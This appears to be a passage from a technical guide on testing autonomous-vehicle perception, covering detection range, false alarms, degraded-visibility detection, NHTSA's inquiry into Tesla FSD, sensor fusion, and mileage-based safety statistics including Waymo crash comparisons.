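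Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss every time. If just one stopped car in 1,000 were always missed, the chance of a crash would be at least 1 in 1,000, nearly 90 times their figure, even though the miss rate per image would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) fed artificial missed detections to the open-source driving software Apollo as it followed another vehicle to a red light. Detecting the vehicle in a larger share of images reduced collisions only until that share reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and the software could often cope with many short gaps.

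Short interruptions in tracking were dangerous in a different test, in which a pedestrian crossed the road. The simulated perception system detected the pedestrian in every image but often treated them as a new object. When this happened about half the time, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, much as Uber's software failed in Tempe. Testers should therefore report the longest gap in detection and the number of times the software loses an object's history.

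### Turning detection range into a speed limit

The distance at which detection becomes reliable determines how fast the vehicle can safely drive. Take the speed of the Tesla that hit the trailer at Delray Beach, 69 mph or 30.8 metres per second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

30.8 × 0.5 + 30.8² / (2 × 7) = 15.4 + 67.8 ≈ 83 metres

to stop. Now suppose fog cuts reliable detection to 60 metres. The car uses 15.4 metres before the brakes act and has 44.6 metres left. It hits a stationary obstacle at

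√(30.8² − 2 × 7 × 44.6) ≈ 18 metres per second (40 mph).

To stop within a detection range d, the car must not exceed

v = −a × t + √(a² × t² + 2 × a × d),

where a is the deceleration and t the delay. For 60 metres this gives 25.7 metres per second, or about 92 km/h. Fog often leaves the road damp, however, and weaker braking lowers the limit considerably.

| Reliable detection range | Highest speed, braking at 7 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 4 m/s² |
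|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 60 m | 92 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 95 km/h |

If the vehicle can measure its own detection range while driving, the developer can program these limits into it. Otherwise the developer has to write them into the operational design domain (ODD), for example by excluding fog on roads where traffic moves faster than 70 km/h. Range figures, which NHTSA has also demanded, are useful only with a definition of "reliable". A system that detects half of all trucks at 100 metres and nearly all of them at 60 has a range of 60 metres for this purpose.

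### False alarms and the choice of threshold

A developer could extend the range by lowering the confidence threshold, but this would cause more unnecessary braking. Kaul and colleagues score a false alarm by multiplying its duration by the average braking it seems to require. In one recording, a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. It never required more than gentle braking, yet its score reached 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h of unnecessary slowing. The score measures nuisance and doesn't predict how much a car would actually slow, since the worst phantom scored 200 metres per second, far above the speed of any road car.

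The comparison of detectors shows the conflict between phantom detections and misses. In one collection, a system combining lidar and cameras produced 3,440 phantom cars, against 36,239 for a lidar-only system, but it had more misses rated critical, 919 against 696. All the systems used the same numerical threshold, which can be strict for one detector and lenient for another, so a different setting might have changed the comparison.

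If the confidence score is a true probability p that the obstacle exists, the vehicle should brake when the expected harm of driving on is greater than that of braking:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (M + F),

where M is the harm of a miss and F the harm of a false alarm. If hitting the obstacle would be 99 times as harmful as braking for nothing, the vehicle should brake at any probability above 1%. F is larger with a truck close behind. The vehicle can also respond in steps, easing off at low confidence and braking hard only when it is more certain. Unfortunately, confidence scores are often least trustworthy for unfamiliar objects, so this formula is no substitute for testing the threshold.

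Waiting for several detections in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. The emergency braking monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) works this way. In trials with crossing road users, it commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and in 1.1% of harmless encounters. At that false alarm rate, a vehicle that met 1,000 harmless crossings for every dangerous one would make about 11 needless emergency stops per dangerous encounter. The designers accept the missed collisions because the monitor is a last resort behind the main driving system, but the same settings would be hard to defend in a vehicle with no other protection.

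### Writing a pass criterion for fog

A pass criterion should state the condition, the speed, the errors that count and the number of tests, and the developer should write it before seeing the results. For stationary trucks in fog, it might require the following on a damp road at 18 metres per second (65 km/h):

- The system reports a truck in the lane, seen from behind or from the side, by the time it is 60 metres away.
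- It then loses the truck for no more than half a second in total before the vehicle stops.
- On matching approaches with an empty lane, needless braking never takes more than 3.5 metres per second off the vehicle's speed, roughly the limit that Kaul and colleagues cite from the European test programme Euro NCAP.

At this speed, the vehicle needs about 50 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared. The other ten metres allow for the half-second gap, provided the vehicle coasts during it. The test includes an empty lane because a system could otherwise pass by braking for everything. Schäfer and Cichon built a similar check into their rail-yard tests, in which the locomotive had to stop for a cube on its own track and drive past one on the neighbouring track.

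The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the situation occurs. If a vehicle meets a stopped truck in fog once per million kilometres, and the developer tolerates one crash in that situation per 100 million kilometres, the system may fail in at most 1% of approaches. About 300 approaches without a failure would support that limit with 95% confidence. The approaches need to involve different trucks, roads and banks of fog, because 300 approaches to the same truck mostly repeat one result.

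A detector should be harder to pass when it has been tested on fewer images. Salay and colleagues had 67 images of crowded scenes, and the detector missed the car ahead in 4.5% of them, slightly less often than in uncrowded scenes. But with so few images, the true rate could have been as high as 11%, which raised their upper limit on the chance of a dangerous run of misses about 180-fold.

If the system fails at 60 metres but is reliable at 45, the developer can keep the ten-metre margin and repeat the test at about 15 metres per second (53 km/h). On a road where driving that slowly would be dangerous, the developer has to exclude this kind of fog from the ODD and give the vehicle a way to recognise it.

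## Testing whether the system notices that it cannot see

A vehicle can slow down for fog only if it detects that fog has shortened its view. This function is called degradation detection. It needs its own tests because the object list doesn't show when the sensors are missing something. When glare hides a truck, the list looks the same as it would on an empty road.

### From lost contrast to a safe response

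A system can detect degraded sensing from signs in the sensor data, such as the low contrast of a foggy image or the white patch left by glare. Mud on the lens appears as a patch that stays in the same place in the image while the rest of the scene moves. A lidar in fog receives weak echoes from droplets close to the vehicle and loses echoes from distant objects. A vehicle with a detailed map can also record the distance at which it first detects mapped road signs. If that distance drops from 150 metres to 50, the vehicle can no longer see as far, whatever the cause.

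The main measurement is the time from the onset of poor visibility to the moment the function recognises it. The tester has to define onset without relying on the function under test. A reading from a visibility meter beside the track would do, but it is better to use the moment when the object detector starts to lose a target that it detects reliably in clear air, because fog that looks thick to a person may not affect a particular sensor much. The tester also counts the events the function misses and the alarms it raises on clear days.

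Next, the system has to estimate how far it can still see. This distance varies by object, since a truck with its lights on may be detectable at 80 metres in fog that hides a pedestrian beyond 35. Testers can compare the estimate with the distance at which the detector finds targets placed in the fog. They should report overestimates separately, because underestimates only make the vehicle slow. With braking at 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle that estimates its range at 60 metres may drive at 72 km/h. If its range is actually 40 metres, the safe limit is 58 km/h.

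Suppose the vehicle enters a dust cloud at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and its range falls to those 40 metres, so it should slow to 16 metres per second. If it takes two seconds to recognise the loss of range and then slows at 3 metres per second squared, it drives too fast for what it can see for five seconds and about 110 metres. Recognising the loss within half a second would shorten the distance to about 75 metres.

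Slowing down may not be enough, and a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane in fog is an obstacle. A driverless vehicle should therefore pull over while it can still detect the edge of the road, and testers should record whether and where it stops.

A driver-assistance system responds by alerting the driver, and the important interval is the time between the alert and the loss of function. If a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, an alert one second before the software stops tracking the road leaves two seconds in which nobody is really driving. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 50 metres in that time. Testers also have to measure how long drivers take to respond, using people who have been on a long, dull trip and don't know that an alert is coming.

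### NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that detects what is on the road using only cameras. Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021. It developed a degradation detection system for the camera-only cars and delivered it as a software update.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD killed a 71-year-old woman in Rimrock, Arizona. She had got out of a vehicle after a rear-end collision, and the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare, according to World Auto Forum's *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, under an order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the system's detection of degraded visibility.

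NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, when it had four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA, 2024). By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The failures to detect poor visibility and to detect vehicles plausibly have the same cause. If the same washed-out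 images feed both the object detector and the function that estimates visibility, the warning is most likely to fail when the driver needs it.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weak support for the update. "Affected" could mean only a slightly earlier alert, which might not have prevented the crash, and the analysis gives no evidence that the update would have helped in the other six. Engineers also knew about at least one of the crashes when they began the update. NHTSA is concerned about the updated version too, and is examining six more recent incidents.

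Like the four earlier crashes, these nine do not give a failure rate. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA notes that Tesla also claimed in April 2025 to have made a breakthrough, called direct photon counting, that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Reading the sensor's raw values could plausibly help, because ordinary image processing can flatten differences between very bright areas. But processing cannot recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum value, or restore light that dust has blocked.

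An engineering analysis is the last investigative step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). It is not a finding that the cars are defective. NHTSA sent Tesla new questions in July 2026, with answers due on 12 August. The agency granted Tesla's request for more time on some of them, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to October 2026 and lists no outcome.

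Outsiders may never learn much from Tesla's answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply was entirely confidential. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that, in a separate case brought by the Washington Post, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's software and hardware version data and its crash narratives count as confidential. Without the version data, nobody outside Tesla and the agency can check whether cars with the update still crash in glare.

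### What an examiner asks for

The 24 questions in NHTSA's July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) are a useful model for anyone who has to examine such a function. Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how much time passes between an alert and disengagement. It also has to state how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged or hand over, and whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime.

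NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distances at which its system can detect an object and classify it, each measured in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla lacks these figures, it must provide comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ. It would also be informative if Tesla admitted that nobody had measured the range in fog.

Tesla must also list the conditions that its system cannot recognise. This is probably the hardest question to answer well, since a developer can list only the failures it knows about. NHTSA therefore also asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, and requests ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. Random selection keeps the company from choosing only favourable ones.

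For each version, the agency asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences. An example shows why it needs all four. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving. The function recognises 95 of those minutes, but it also raises a false alarm in 2% of the clear minutes, or 198. About two thirds of its alarms are then false, and drivers will soon learn to ignore them.

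A developer in this position will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold or make the alert less annoying. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and what tests Tesla did to check whether drivers would still notice the alert and respond. It has also asked which changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

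How well an alert works also depends on what drivers believe about the system. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is consistent with the system's performance in testing. A driver who believed that post would have little reason to take over when the road ahead was no longer visible. The agency says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

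### Why a network can be confidently wrong

It might seem simpler to let the recognition network report its own doubts. The difficulty lies in how networks usually produce a confidence score. A typical classifier calculates a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Suppose the only classes are "road" and "truck", with raw scores of 4 and 1. The formula gives "road" a confidence of about 95%. If an unusual image doubles both scores to 8 and 2, the confidence rises to 99.8%, although the network has no more information about the scene. In many common networks, the raw scores can keep growing as the input moves further from the training data. The formula also has no "neither" option, so an object unlike anything in the training data still receives one of the known labels.

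Koopman considers this overconfidence a huge technical challenge that is far from solved, but developers have several partial remedies. They can train five networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt, though networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake. They can also measure how far an input lies from the training data, which is the usual way to detect out-of-distribution inputs while the vehicle is driving.

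Unfamiliarity and poor visibility are different problems, so a vehicle needs a check for each. A vehicle in a new town may see perfectly well even though the images are unfamiliar. Once developers add thousands of foggy images to the training data, fog is familiar, but the truck behind it is still invisible. More training reduces the uncertainty that comes from lack of experience, but not the uncertainty that comes from missing light.

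Schmidt and colleagues tested their density score on artificial fog, which gives an idea of how well the check for unfamiliar inputs works. They measured how often the score ranked a foggy image as stranger than a clear one. A vehicle on the road has no such pair to compare, so it needs a fixed threshold that clear images rarely cross. The last column below estimates the share of foggy images that would cross a threshold set so that 1% of clear images cross it, assuming that the scores of clear and foggy images follow bell curves of equal width.

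| Artificial fog | Foggy image ranked as stranger | Foggy images above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 68% | 5% |
| Medium | 87% | 23% |
| Thick | 98.5% | 77% |

Even this threshold allows far too many false alarms. At ten images per second, a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. A threshold that allowed only one per hour would catch about 17% of thick-fog images. The real distributions may be more favorable than bell curves, and a vehicle can average the score over several seconds. But successive images are so alike that averaging has limited benefit, and it makes the system take longer to recognize the fog.

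### Cameras alone or with radar and lidar

A system that relies only on cameras has to detect from the camera images themselves that its view is obscured. A second kind of sensor provides an independent check. If radar detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead where the camera image shows smooth grey, the camera's view is probably obscured. This is one reason NHTSA's inquiry has revived an old dispute about which sensors a vehicle needs.

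Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Musk makes two arguments for using cameras alone. He argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. He also says that Tesla's cameras became so good that radar added more noise than signal. The second argument has some merit, because radar does produce ghost targets and false detections on metal. A vehicle that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for the false alarms of both.

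Tesla also points to its safety record. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports one collision with airbag deployment per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 2.1 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. This large difference reflects the combined performance of cameras, software and supervising drivers, mostly in good visibility, so it cannot show what radar would have added in fog.

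The nine crashes are evidence on the other side, though they don't prove that radar would have prevented any of them. Radar is less sensitive to stationary objects, so it might have missed a stopped vehicle too. According to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, Musk has said that small, dark animals on grey asphalt are the greatest difficulty in night driving. Lidar emits its own light, so it depends much less on such contrast. Waymo's vehicles carry 4 lidars and 6 radars alongside 13 cameras.

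A comparison of the same car with and without radar, on the same approaches in fog and glare, would be far better evidence than either side's crash figures. Tesla may have relevant evidence. Its earlier replies to NHTSA included an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has requested related test records and internal messages. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the document's contents are not public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow scenario.

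The comparison with human eyes is incomplete unless it covers how drivers respond when they see badly. In fog, sensible drivers slow down. A camera-only vehicle could do the same if it reliably recognised its loss of view, although it would make more slow trips and more stops. If degradation detection is unreliable, using cameras alone is much harder to defend, and NHTSA is investigating how well this detection works. Vehicles with radar also need it, because a vehicle that cannot read lane markings or traffic lights still has to slow down.

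Adding sensors helps most when they fail at different times. Suppose a camera misses 1% of stopped trucks and a radar misses 5%. If the failures are independent and the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports a truck, the vehicle misses 0.01 × 0.05 of the trucks, or 1 in 2,000. Now suppose half of the camera's misses occur when wet snow blocks both sensors. The vehicle then misses at least 1 truck in 200, ten times as many, even though each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged.

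Snow is an obvious shared cause, but others are easier to overlook, such as a bump that shifts the whole sensor mount, a clock error that mismatches the signals, or a network that has learned to ignore the lidar data. The miss rate also depends on the rule for combining the sensors. At Williston, the car's emergency braking required the camera and radar to agree. Under such a rule, the vehicle in the example would miss about 6% of trucks, more than with either sensor alone.

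Testers can look for shared failures by recording each sensor's detections separately on the same approaches. If the sensors failed independently, both would miss the truck in about five of 10,000 approaches. If testers find 50 such misses, they should look for the common cause before relying on the second sensor. They should also cover one sensor at a time and check whether the vehicle detects the blockage.

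Low sun can impair the supervising driver as well as the forward cameras. It dazzles people, as it apparently did at Rimrock, and drivers put on sunglasses because of it. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring will not activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, so low sun can also impair the check on the driver.

### Asking a person for help

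A driverless vehicle can ask a remote assistant for help. Koopman names four conditions for this to be safe. The vehicle has to detect when it needs help, the assistant has to understand the situation, there must be enough time and control to resolve it, and the assistant's mistakes must be rare enough, because the vehicle often cannot catch them.

An overconfident vehicle may not ask for help when it needs it. A company can count the requests its assistants resolve, but that count leaves out every case in which the vehicle should have asked and didn't. To estimate how often this happens, testers need scenes they know are beyond the system's ability, such as a track test with the cameras partly covered. They can then measure how often the vehicle asks for help and how much range it has left when it does.

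An assistant may need more than live video to understand the situation. Koopman mentions an assistant who has to decide whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck, or whether something is under the tyres. After the San Francisco crash, an assistant would have needed a replay to see what had happened seconds earlier. A company can test whether assistants understand such situations by showing them recorded incidents and asking them to explain each one before they give an instruction.

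Fog makes remote assistance difficult because the assistant sees through the vehicle's own cameras. A person may recognise a faint shape that the software has missed, but cannot recover detail that never reached the sensor. The assistant can still help decide whether the vehicle should wait or where it could go next, provided it has already slowed or stopped by itself. Some companies may also forbid assistants to move a vehicle remotely, for good safety reasons, so an assistant who correctly identifies the problem may still be unable to get the vehicle out of the road. Tests should measure the time from the request for help to an instruction that works, and compare it with how long the vehicle can safely wait where it is.

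Koopman gives the example of a vehicle that cannot tell the colour of a traffic light and asks an assistant. If the assistant wrongly answers "green", the vehicle has no basis for rejecting the answer. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a fleet that asked 10,000 such questions a month would receive about ten wrong answers. Companies can measure the error rate by including recorded scenes with known answers in the assistants' training and regular checks.

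Koopman also attributes every automated vehicle incident in the news to a failure of one of the four conditions, which seems too broad because some situations develop too quickly for any request to help. His warning about surges in requests is more convincing. He gives the example of a power outage that confuses many vehicles at once, and a fog bank could do the same. If 100 vehicles ask for help at the same time, and ten assistants need one minute for each, the last vehicles wait nine minutes before anyone looks at their video. Testing one vehicle with one attentive assistant would not reveal this delay, so a company has to rehearse a surge with the number of assistants it would have on duty.

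## What miles driven without a crash can prove

Track tests and simulations examine a vehicle one condition at a time. On public roads, conditions occur in their natural mixture, and perception, planning, braking and remote assistance have to work together. A long drive without a crash is therefore evidence about the whole vehicle. The strength of that evidence depends on the distance and on how often a human driver would crash over the same distance.

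### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a vehicle has a fixed chance r of a fatal crash in each mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To show that the true rate is below r, the developer keeps driving until a vehicle with rate r would have only a small chance of such a clean run. If C is the desired confidence, that chance is 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) = 1 − C gives

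n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between events at rate r. The 95% means that a vehicle with a rate of r or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a vehicle that passes has a 95% probability of being safe enough.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. For injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the distance is 3.9 million miles, which would take the same fleet two months.

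| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is a minimum because it allows no events. If one death occurred, the test would require about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Even a vehicle ten times as safe as the average driver would have a 26% chance of failing the 275-million-mile test by having at least one death.

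Companies can measure the rate of injury crashes much sooner than the rate of deaths. But a vehicle could have few injury crashes and still cause too many deaths if its rare failures happen at high speed, as when the two Teslas in Florida drove under trailers at about 70 mph.

A developer also has to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only the total of four errors, an assessor could not tell how many were misses. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious use of such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

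### When earlier miles lose their value

The formula assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose a vehicle crashes ten times as often per mile in heavy rain as in dry weather. In a city where 5% of miles are driven in heavy rain, the overall crash rate is 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the dry rate. In a city where 30% are, it is 3.7 times the dry rate. The same vehicle and software would crash about two and a half times as often in the second city. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. An assessor could then weight these probabilities by how often each situation occurs in a new city, although the estimates for rarer situations would be based on few miles.

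The driving conditions also have to be representative. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from the RAND graph that about a million miles would support a claim about crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the miles must come "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of the human drivers. A company that suspends its service in storms collects easier miles than human drivers, who sometimes have to drive in them.

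The assumption of independence is also doubtful. One fog bank can surround a hundred vehicles, and since they run the same software, they may all miss the same stopped truck. Larger fleets make this problem worse. The formula gives the same confidence for 275 million miles whatever the fleet's size, but Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would drive them over a dozen winters, whereas 10,000 cars would finish in less than seven weeks, perhaps without any snow.

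Software updates are probably the biggest difficulty. If 20 successive releases split 275 million clean miles equally, each would have 13.75 million. Those miles alone would only show that a release's death rate was below about 22 per 100 million miles, 20 times the human rate. Developers can reasonably reply that a new release is usually better than the last, but retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation. They may also be tempted to keep counting an old release's clean miles while dismissing its crashes as repaired, but a change big enough to make the crashes irrelevant may also make the clean miles less relevant.

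### Adding what the developer already knew

The zero-failure formula ignores the simulations, track tests and supervised drives that a developer runs before a driverless vehicle enters traffic. Bayesian inference combines this earlier knowledge, called the prior, with the new miles. In its usual form, it needs a probability for every possible crash rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on these probabilities, which nobody can justify in such detail.

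Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial claim, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below ε". Many probability distributions fit this claim, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

For a fleet with no crashes, this worst case is simple. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let r be the higher rate that the developer wants to rule out. If the claim is true, the least favourable rate is ε itself, because a fleet with that rate is the least likely to stay free of crashes. If the claim is false, the least favourable rate is just above r, because driving takes longest to expose a vehicle that barely fails the target. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is below r is at least

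θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−rn)).

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use the same target as Kalra and Paddock. They report that a developer who starts with 90% confidence that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than the target needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence. The formula above also gives 69 million, and shows how much the result depends on the prior.

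| Prior confidence that the vehicles are 100 times safer than the target | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A developer who starts with 95% confidence needs no miles, so a reviewer should be suspicious of that prior. "A hundred times safer" means about one death per nine billion miles, and no test before release could measure that rate directly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one of the researchers behind the method accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the prior. The method at least requires the developer to state the prior, so a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it.

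The calculation still assumes that the miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to cases where the assessor doubts that assumption.

### How one clean period can justify the next

Bishop and colleagues also consider the easier question of how likely the fleet is to drive a limited further distance without a mishap. The answer can support a decision about the next few months, even when nobody can yet prove how safe the vehicles are over their lifetime.

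For example, suppose a developer is 90% confident that the mishap rate is low enough to neglect, and makes no claim about what the rate is otherwise. The fleet then drives a million miles without a mishap. A very high rate is now unlikely, because it would probably have caused a mishap already. A very low rate would do little harm over the next few million miles. The worst case for the next three million miles is a rate in between, about one mishap every two million miles. Even if the whole of the initial 10% probability is assigned to that rate, the chance of driving those three million miles without a mishap is about 95%.

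If a 5% risk is acceptable, a million clean miles can therefore justify driving three million more. If those are clean too, the total of four million justifies another 12 million. Bishop and colleagues call the limit of such a period the confidence horizon. A growing fleet reaches it sooner, since three times as many vehicles drive three million miles in the time the original fleet needed for one million. Before the fleet has any clean miles, the prior in this example guarantees only a 90% chance of avoiding a mishap, so the developer would need a safety driver or a stronger prior to begin.

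Earlier miles count for less after a change of season or city. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with the same software. The share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

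The benefit of winter driving also levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor has 84.4% confidence that the vehicle fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this only to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. This is a favourable example, since a vehicle moving from summer to winter would have much weaker grounds for claiming that the new conditions are no worse. The example also does not cover software updates, which the researchers leave to future work.

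### Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven far enough to be compared directly with human drivers. Waymo reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes on surface streets with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

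| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 predicted from the human rate. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than 58, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For injury crashes, Waymo had about 183, compared with about 1,024 predicted from the human rate, and the interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. These intervals don't account for any error in the human rate.

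The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with a predicted 404. In front-to-rear crashes, it had 88, compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48%. In some of these, another driver presumably hit the Waymo from behind, which its software can do less to prevent.

The method comes from Waymo's peer-reviewed studies. One of them, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks. Waymo sells the rides it studied, and it chose both which outcomes to measure and which benchmark to use. But it also publishes its crash list and mileage, so outsiders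 can repeat the calculation or try a different benchmark.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. According to Waymo, its taxis had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo says this study is still under peer review. An earlier study over 3.8 million miles has passed review, and two of its six authors also worked on the 56.7-million-mile study.

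### Independent results and the main criticisms

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides a more independent check. IIHS researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and cases that were not real crashes on public roads, and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

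The results varied by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and count different crashes. A claim that Waymo has "90% fewer crashes" in San Francisco is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of crash.

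IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The other companies publish their crashes because federal rules require it, but they do not publish their mileage. IIHS considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Critics most often object to the choice of benchmark. Waymo compares itself with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones and people in old cars. This comparison can help show whether replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The insurance results suggest that newer cars explain little of the gap, but no comparable result exists for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

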